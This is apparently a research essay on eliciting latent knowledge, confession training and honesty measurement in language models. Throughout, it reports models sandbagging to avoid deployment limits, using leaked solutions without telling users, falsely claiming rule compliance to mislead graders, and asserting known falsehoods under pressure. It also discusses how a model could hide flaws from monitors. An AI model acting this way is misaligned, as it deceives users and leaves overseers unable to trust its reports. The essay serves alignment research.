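The argument depends on the fault being easy to prove. Suppose a flaw is spread throughout an answer, and the grader accepts an honest account of it 40% of the time but accepts "no problems found" 50% of the time. Training would then favor denying the flaw. To catch the denial, the grader would have to check the whole answer, which is the original problem of oversight. Confessions should therefore work best for deliberate shortcuts and worst for flaws that are hard to prove.

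Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure whether it had broken one. When it hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference, so the model had not simply learned to confess to everything. This is evidence that the untrained model was reporting less than it could, though training may also have made it better at checking its work.

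The results were worse in tests of sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. The model learned that scoring above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid that.

OpenAI says that when models fail to confess, they are nearly always genuinely confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. In those cases, the model wasn't withholding a fault it had noticed. But a model that hid a fault well could also look confused, so this explanation is easier to trust for ambiguous word counts than for tests of sandbagging. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

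### What models leave out when they report on their own work

Recent system cards contain several measurements of how often models misreport their own work. The rates differ enormously depending on what counts as misreporting.

False statements are rare by some measures. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a classifier to examine reports the model wrote during training. In the set of tasks that allows the best comparison, 0.18% of the model's final reports clearly contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flagged only clear-cut cases.

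Omissions can be far more common than false reports. Anthropic also gave the models programming tasks where the solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A model with a very low rate of false reports can therefore still leave out something its user would want to know. The two figures don't show that omissions are hundreds of times as common in ordinary use, because they come from different tasks and Anthropic designed the second test to tempt the models.

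Anthropic gave Mythos 5 records of programming sessions that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked it to summarize what it had done. Some requests began with praise. Digital Applied (2026), which reviewed the card for engineering teams, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user, so both rates are probably higher than in normal use.

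This improvement suggests that much of the earlier failure to report flaws was not due to a fixed inability. But the request stayed the same while the models changed, so the newer model may just be better at spotting the failures. Anthropic writes that there is "no bright line between a model ignoring mistakes and simply missing them". It treats both as possible alignment failures, because as models get better at finding errors, an unreported error is more likely to be one the model ignored.

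OpenAI reports similar progress. On programming tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements in its final message four times as often as Astra did, including false reports that it had checked its work. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. Inability is a less likely explanation in this second test, since a missing tool is easy to describe.

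### What honesty requires

These measurements differ partly because honesty has several parts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three that Anthropic uses: asserting only what one believes to be true, expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and not creating false impressions. Missing critiques also raise the question of whether a model volunteers information that matters.

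*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether models assert what they believe to be false. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), researchers first ask the model for its belief, then put it in a situation that encourages it to lie, and check whether it contradicts that belief. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. Some ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, some make it decide whether to stand by a falsehood it produced earlier, and some tempt it to invent statistics.

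Comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs separates honesty from accuracy. A model that states a wrong date it believes is inaccurate but not dishonest. It is dishonest if it gives the right date when asked neutrally and a wrong one under pressure. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than the Claude models released shortly before it. When a system prompt called for it, the model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognized that the claim was false but went along with the request, partly because it considered the claim "low-harm". Researchers can be confident that the model was able to answer correctly, because it had written the truth in its reasoning before it gave the false answer.

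MASK is of little use for studying silence, because a model that leaves out a flaw doesn't contradict its belief that the flaw exists. But the omission can still create a false impression. Xie and colleagues tested this by having models write reports for a UK parliamentary committee. They rewrote a key claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period. With a basic prompt, the reports omitted both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited. A prompt listing the committee chair's duties reduced this to 33%.

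Among the 723 claims cited with both prompts, the models restored limitations to 139 and removed them from 51 when given the list of duties, so the improvement wasn't only due to their choosing different claims. The overall rates are less certain, because three human annotators' estimates of the share of claims that had lost both limitations ranged from 14% to 85%. But the example shows how a report can repeat the witness's finding correctly and still give readers a false idea of the evidence.

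A model can report a flaw and still mislead through its wording. In one of Anthropic's tests, a program treated missing ages as zero, which lowered the average age. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed the problem and told the user. Mythos 5 told the user that two of the 42 records had no age and that the zeros skewed the results, but it kept the zeros and called this a "convention". A reader who skimmed the message could mistake an obvious error for a deliberate choice. The message still contained a valid critique by the definition used here.

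Whether failing to volunteer information is dishonest depends on what the other person can reasonably expect. A translator can leave a book's argument without comment and mislead nobody, but an accountant who signs off a set of accounts and leaves out a known error misleads the people who rely on them, because the signature implies that the accountant found no such error. A model that has agreed to check an answer is closer to the accountant.

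In its test of false premises, Anthropic asks a model directly whether something exists, then asks how people usually apply it. If the model rejects the premise in its first answer but accepts it in its second, Anthropic considers this dishonest, because the model is accepting something it knows to be false. This strict view is reasonable if the model still represents the premise as false when it answers the second question. But the second question may not prompt the model to check whether the thing exists. The model's reasoning or activations on that question would distinguish knowingly accepting a false premise from failing to check it.

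### Four kinds of missing critique

Applied to a model that correctly judges an answer to be flawed, these parts of honesty separate four cases:

| What happens | Does the model assert what it believes false? | Does it create a false impression? | Does it fail to volunteer something it could report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't put the flaw into words | No | Not if it reports the verdict | No |
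| It could name the flaw, but nothing prompts it to | No | Only if the reader expects it to report flaws | Yes |
| It deliberately leaves the flaw out | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes |
| It names a flaw that isn't there, or isn't the reason for the verdict | Perhaps | Usually | Only if it could have named the real one |

In the first case, the honest answer would be something like "This looks wrong, but I can't tell where." That is a poor critique, and the 2022 experiment had no way to reward it because its labelers were looking for specific flaws.

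The second case covers ordinary lapses. Phan and colleagues found hidden self-corrections, in which a model replaces a wrong sum with the right one without mentioning the change. These might belong here if the model noticed the mistake. The final answer is correct, so the omission may do no harm, but it would be harder to excuse if the user had asked whether the reasoning was sound.

Deliberate omission requires more evidence than the other cases. The model must represent the flaw, be able to describe it, and leave it out because of the consequences of reporting it. A trace in which the model plans the omission would be strong evidence. A pattern of reporting flaws except when a report would disadvantage the model would also be strong evidence, as long as the flaws are no harder to find in those cases.

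The difficult case is the confabulated critique, in which a model sincerely judges an answer to be wrong but invents the reason. For example, a model might correctly judge a sum to be wrong because the digits fail a quick check, then write that the third digit should be 7 when the error is in the first digit.

This is arguably an honest mistake. The model may have no belief about the third digit before it writes the critique, in which case the critique doesn't contradict anything it believes. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects also gave false explanations for their choices, and few people would call them liars. A prompt that demands a critique makes the problem worse, because it doesn't give the model the option of saying that it doesn't know. The reader still learns that the sum is wrong.

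When a model names a digit in its critique, it implies that it has some basis for choosing that digit. If it has none, it has expressed far more certainty than it should, which is a failure to be honest about uncertainty. The model also suggests that this digit explains its verdict. Someone who checks the digit and finds nothing wrong may decide that the whole answer is fine, and the invented reason will then have done more damage than giving no reason. A sincere verdict doesn't excuse this, because the model makes a separate claim in the critique.

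The second argument is stronger when the model would reject its own critique. The 2022 paper offers a way to check this because its models could also estimate whether a critique was valid. If a model writes that the third digit is wrong and then gives that critique a 5% chance of being valid, it has asserted something it has good reason to doubt. If it gives a 95% chance, it is probably just mistaken. The 2022 scores are an imperfect test because they predict labelers' opinions, but comparing them with the critiques doesn't require knowing the model's motives.

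A critique can also name a real flaw, such as a typo, that played no part in the verdict. The flaw exists, but the suggestion that it explains the verdict is false. This won't matter to someone who is just fixing typos, but someone who takes the typo to be the main problem may overlook a serious flaw in the argument.

### What a gap alone can show about honesty

Most forms of withholding were unlikely in the 2022 experiment. The prompt asked for a critique, and the model was trained to imitate examples, with no reward for pleasing anyone or passing a test. The labelers were told to stick to one issue at a time, which may have led the model to leave out flaws it could have named. Such omissions would not suggest concealment, and they would explain why several critiques recovered more than a single one did.

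A model trying to conceal flaws would also do better to judge a flawed answer to be sound. To produce a positive gap, it has to correctly judge that the answer is flawed and then fail to explain why, which still reveals that there is a flaw.

Hiding flaws widens the gap only if the model still marks the answers as flawed. Suppose a model detects flaws in 80 of 100 flawed answers and could name 60 of them. If it reports everything, it catches 80 and explains 60, a gap of 20. If it leaves 30 of the 60 out of its critiques but still marks those answers as flawed, it catches 80 and explains 30, a gap of 50. If it also passes those 30 answers, it catches 50 and explains 30, and the gap is 20 again.

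| Behavior | Catches | Explains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything it can | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Hides 30 flaws in both verdicts and critiques | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Hides 30 flaws in critiques only | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Calls every answer sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap can therefore be the same for a model that reports every flaw it can explain and one that hides half of them. It also disappears if a model denies every flaw. This weakens Leike's suggestion that a small gap would be reassuring, because a second copy of a model will report a flaw the first copy planted only if the second has no more reason to hide it than a neutral judge would have.

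A change in the gap is more informative than its size. If a model explains more of the same flaws after a follow-up question, and the experiment controls for the extra attempt and for false admissions, the model had probably left out something it could report. Calling that omission dishonest would also require evidence that the model had detected those flaws when it wrote the first critique, and that the omission misled someone who was relying on the model to report them.

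## What the gap shows about eliciting latent knowledge

When a model rejects an answer without naming the flaw, people at least have a warning that something is wrong. If the model accepts a flawed answer and names no flaw, they get no warning. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when nobody can check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment organization, set out the problem.

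### A vault with unreliable cameras

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating many sensors and machines. One model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

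Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The video could look the same whether a sequence keeps a thief out, lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. But the predictor presumably had to compute what would happen in the room to predict the video, so if the diamond is gone, its internal computation should contain that fact.

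Extra cameras would make deception harder, but the system would still be searching for plans that look good on all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather get the information from the predictor. They imagine adding a reporter that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Someone could then ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. An honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

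In its simplest form, then, ELK asks only for an honest verdict, not for a critique.

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows better. The clearest sign that it knows better is correctly predicting the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. This is a stricter test of knowledge than whether the model gives a correct verdict.

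### Two reporters that earn the same score

The predictor may represent the room differently from the way a person does. It might track what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in the thief's bag or out of the country. A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's representation into the person's. In this example, it would locate the diamond in the predictor's representation and report which of the three places it is in.

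A *human simulator* is a reporter that takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people are sure about, such as a clumsy theft in plain view. In these cases, a person would conclude what actually happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score. Any mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 videos, an ideal direct translator disagrees with 100 labels, while an ideal human simulator disagrees with none.

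Training might still produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed what is happening, and reading off the result may be easier than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a way it might fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers better training data. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows about the tampering and can label it correctly, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observers. But a reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of gets a perfect score, and it will still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

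Leike proposes measuring the gap with planted flaws. Whoever plants a flaw knows it is there, so a judge can't score well by missing the same flaws a reader misses. However, the method only covers flaws that people can understand, because a person has to plant them on purpose.

AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this may not be enough either. Acquiring some kinds of knowledge by training a network to make predictions may take much less compute than building assistants that can explain that knowledge. In their example, a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could take far less compute to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

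The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for other ideas, and its *ELK prize results* explains why some of them fell short. A human simulator contains a model of what people believe, so one might penalize reporters that make it easier to predict people's beliefs. But a human simulator with sufficiently scrambled workings wouldn't help with those predictions, so it would escape the penalty and its answers would be as misleading as before.

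### Two reporters on one model

The discriminator and critic of 2022 are both reporters in this sense, and they share one network. If the discriminator labels an answer flawed and the critique names no valid flaw, anyone can see that the critique has left something unexplained. A positive gap is therefore a visible case of unreported information, though that information may be only that the answer resembles other bad ones.

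Saunders and colleagues cite ELK when they discuss the limits of their method. They write that the method does not help when a model "cannot put into words what the problem is", and that this may be a core difficulty of alignment. They add that the gap could remain large even after much effort.

ELK also shows how a model's knowledge could stay hidden even when there is no gap. Suppose the vault system proposes 100 plans, and the diamond disappears in 20 of them. The video looks odd in 12 of those and perfect in the other 8. If the judge and the critic both imitate people, they will catch and explain the same 12 thefts and miss the other 8.

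| Judge | Critic | Thefts caught | Thefts explained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | Imitates people | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Reports what the predictor knows | Imitates people | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Reports what the predictor knows | Reports what the predictor knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If researchers made only the judge honest, the gap would grow from 0 to 8, even though people would be safer. A growing gap can therefore be a sign of progress, and the gap can be zero either when the judge and the critic are both honest or when neither is.

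These figures are based on what actually happened to the diamond. For summarization, the 2022 method relied on people to score the selected answers. People scoring the diamond cases would count the 8 invisible thefts as successes, so an honest judge would get no credit for rejecting them. A critic that correctly called the diamond a fake would also get none, unless someone could confirm it.

A gap is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for latent knowledge of a flaw:

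| | The model has information about the flaw that its critiques leave out | The model has no such information |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gap | It rejects a summary because the summary says soldiers came for the mother when they took the father, but its critique is about the wording | It rejects a summary because it recognizes the style of a careless writer, and it has no flaw to name |
| No gap | The judge and critic both imitate people and approve a plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal | It rejects a sum because one digit is wrong, and its critique gives the correct digit |

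The 2022 result on summarization belongs in the top row, but the measurement can't show which column it belongs in. Most likely both contribute, since the model probably represented the flaws in some summaries, while others may just have resembled bad summaries.

The bottom-left case is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the gap as a safety measure, because comparing verdicts with critiques will never reveal it. It may not be purely hypothetical, since Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can rank answers better than a model's own verdicts do.

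### Would closing the gap be enough?

Saunders and colleagues think a model that can explain why every poor answer is poor is doing less than "explaining to humans everything it knows", but that this ability could still be a substantial step towards solving the technical side of alignment.

But a measured gap of zero doesn't guarantee such explanations, so closing the gap would give people less than Saunders and colleagues hope for unless the verdicts were also good.

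"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" acknowledges this danger. A discriminator trained on people's faulty labels might prefer misleading answers, and a developer who used it to select answers would end up with a system that misleads. The paper adds that this could happen even if the model that writes the answers would not easily fool itself. This is essentially the vault problem, with summaries instead of videos.

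Closing the gap would still help a lot on tasks like the 2022 summaries. A critique for every rejected answer would let people correct many of their own labels, and the corrected labels would train better judges. Those judges might still imitate people, but they would be imitating people who had seen the critiques.

Researchers disagree mainly about how far this process can go. Critiques and debate both use AI to help people evaluate AI. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work as well as anyone could hope, and still find that the methods could fail when a model understands a problem that people cannot grasp within practical limits, even with help. If such problems are rare, closing the gap would address most of what matters. If they are common in advanced science or engineering, a model could explain everything people can follow and still leave out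 the most important flaw. Christiano and colleagues concede that the problems they worry about may never arise, but fear there would be little warning if they did.

Solving the simplest form of ELK would not close the gap either. Someone who gets an honest "no" about the diamond can reject the plan, but does not learn from it how to repair the plan. That may be enough for safety, because the vault's owner can choose another plan, but an engineer who has to fix a faulty design needs the critique.

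### Methods that give a better verdict

Much of the research on latent knowledge has tried to recover yes-or-no verdicts. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth signal in a model's activations without using labels. It records the activations for a question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then searches for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. *Article review discovering latent knowledge* explains that the method looks at activations instead of output because a model trained to continue text writes what is likely, whether or not it matches what the model knows. For example, such a model might write in fluent Danish that it doesn't speak Danish.

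Truth passes this consistency test, but so does any other property that reverses when the answer does. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could pick up a different property, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt. A person's judgment of the answer would also reverse, so passing the test doesn't rule out a human simulator.

The same year, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, deliberately built test models whose answers differed from their knowledge. Its *MAD research update* describes training these "quirky" models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule stands in for a fallible supervisor. A method meant to find what the model knows should return Alice's answer even when the model is answering as Bob.

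The group also tried to detect when a model was answering like Bob, without labels for the two modes. This is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the vault. Researchers first look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces its usual pattern of predictions. Normally, the camera keeps showing a diamond because the diamond is still there. If the system predicts the same picture for a different reason, they treat that prediction as suspect.

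Such an alarm signals that the reason has changed but doesn't describe the new reason, so it can't serve as a critique. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a follow-up on quirky models, concluded that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs further advances before it can be relied on for high-stakes ones.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also uses consistency, but applies it to whole sets of answers. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels in which the model assigns each label a high probability given the others. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels. They tested this with Llama 3 models on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and on judging which of two responses is better. Training on the model's own labels worked as well as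 training on correct labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

Beating the crowdworkers' labels suggests that the method does more than imitate those workers. It is weaker evidence against human simulation in general. Well-informed people know the answers to all the mathematics problems and the questions about misconceptions, so a model that simulated an expert would do just as well. The researchers also report gains over human labels on tasks where models are much better than people, which is closer to what ELK requires. An assistant trained this way did about as well on average as one trained on high-quality human labels, but worse on mathematics and coding, where a missed flaw often matters most. All of these results concern labels, so the method might improve a model's verdicts without producing any critiques.

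### Extracting secrets from models trained to keep them

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried to extract models' hidden knowledge in words. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

| Secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor has to do |
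|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about it | Name the word in one guess |
| An instruction in the user's prompt, written in an encoding called Base64 | Follows it | Describe the instruction, with five guesses |
| The user's gender | Fits its advice to it | Choose between male and female |

Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used their secrets. On tasks that needed the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original model with the secret in its prompt. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than in the 2022 experiment, where nobody could say what a correct verdict depended on.

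The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, because its secrecy training applied mainly to its own replies. With these methods, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the hidden instructions and on gender. Guessing would get gender right half the time, so 90% there corresponds to 80% after correcting for chance.

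The methods worked much less well on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that particular English word. When the researchers also asked for the word in another language, the success rate improved notably. So a model can have information that it can give in one form but not in another. A missing critique could have a similarly narrow cause.

The 2022 prompt already used a mild version of this technique by supplying the word "Yes". The gap on summarization remained, so it wasn't due to the model refusing to admit that there was a flaw. Someone would still have to check for invented flaws, as with that prompt.

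Cywiński and colleagues also tried reading the secrets from the model's activations. One method, the logit lens, shows which words a model would output if its computation stopped partway through. Another breaks the activations down into features that people can label. Both generally helped the auditor when the model was answering ordinary requests. The same readings hardly helped when taken from the original model, which had never learned the secrets, so the information came from what the model had learned and not just from the conversation.

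These methods did worse when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model that has learned to refuse such questions can do so without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. This complicates any search for the knowledge behind a missing critique. If a flaw doesn't appear in the activations while the model writes its critique, the model may still have represented the flaw when it gave its verdict.

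The secrets were also much simpler than a critique, and the researchers knew that each one could be put into words. The experiment shows that some methods work well when a model withholds what it knows, but it doesn't test what happens when a model can't put what it has detected into words.

### Translating activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted activations from the original model at placeholder positions in the copy's prompt, followed by a question in plain English. They trained the copy on about a million examples of questions whose answers they knew, such as what instructions the original model had received, whether a statement it had read was true, or which words came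 just before or after those that produced the activations.

This closely resembles the basic ELK method of training a reporter on questions with known answers and hoping it answers the rest honestly. The secret-keeping models make it possible to test that hope. A person reading a model's refusals would not learn the secret, so an oracle that only inferred what a reader would conclude would fail. With one question per case, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

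So the oracles had learned at least some translation. But their success rates were modest, and people already have words for everything they had to find. On the hidden instructions, the oracle did much worse than the simpler method of writing the first words of the model's reply.

A person could ask an oracle what is wrong with the answer the model has just read, and the oracle's reply could be a checkable critique. It is less certain that the reply would reveal the *model's* knowledge. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn of text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that. If an oracle did this with a flawed proof, it might find the flaw itself, even if the model under study had missed it. The critique would be just as useful to an overseer, but it would not be evidence of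 latent knowledge. Bauer and colleagues also describe current oracles as prone to vagueness and hallucination. Their four improvements to training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, and it distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle doesn't mention a flaw, the model may still have represented it.

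An oracle's stated confidence may not help to sort good answers from bad ones. Miao and Ungar found that the direction in a model's activations that tracks its written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction that tracks correctness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites their work and reports the same problem in oracles.

Some researchers use oracles only for verdicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment, then compares how strongly the oracle favors each answer. It presents the options in both orders to cancel out any preference for the last one. The resulting score is much like the 2022 critiqueability score and doesn't identify what revealed the test to the model.

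### Explanations that have to rebuild the activations

All of these oracles learn from answers that researchers already know. Anthropic developed a method that avoids this, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation *h* into a short text. Another sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt version, *ĥ*, as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

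$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their cases closely resembles a missing critique. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the texts generated from its activations, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and it registered that something was incorrect only as it wrote the answer. A different method of tracing the computation confirmed that the model had relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's. The missing critique would have been that the tool's result was wrong, which anyone could check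 by doing the arithmetic.

In another case, the instructions for a programming task banned macros, a kind of shorthand in code. Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The texts described that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had not written that it intended this. A reader can confirm from the code that the model broke the rule, but its motive is much harder to confirm.

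Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the information in these texts. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They took the text for one of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the model uses the knowledge than a probe's accuracy is, because editing the text's meaning changed the output in the way the new meaning would predict.

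However, the texts contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, claims about the general theme of the passage the model was reading were right 64% of the time, but claims about specific details were right only 24% of the time. A critique is usually a claim about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs across neighboring tokens.

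False details in a critique do less harm if someone can check them against the answer. If one in four proposed flaws is real and each takes a minute to check, an overseer finds a real flaw about every four minutes. In the vault example, people can't check whether the diamond is a fake, so they would have to trust what the model wrote.

The training itself gives little reason for such trust. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a passage, but the researchers asked Claude for false guesses instead. The trained system still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction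 improved.

One possible reason is that a few true fragments account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when asked to make everything else up, and earlier work had found that the part of the explanation about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The difference in score between true and false explanations might also be larger for a stronger model. But in this experiment, the training score barely distinguished a mostly false account of the activations from a somewhat truer one, just as human labels fail to distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.
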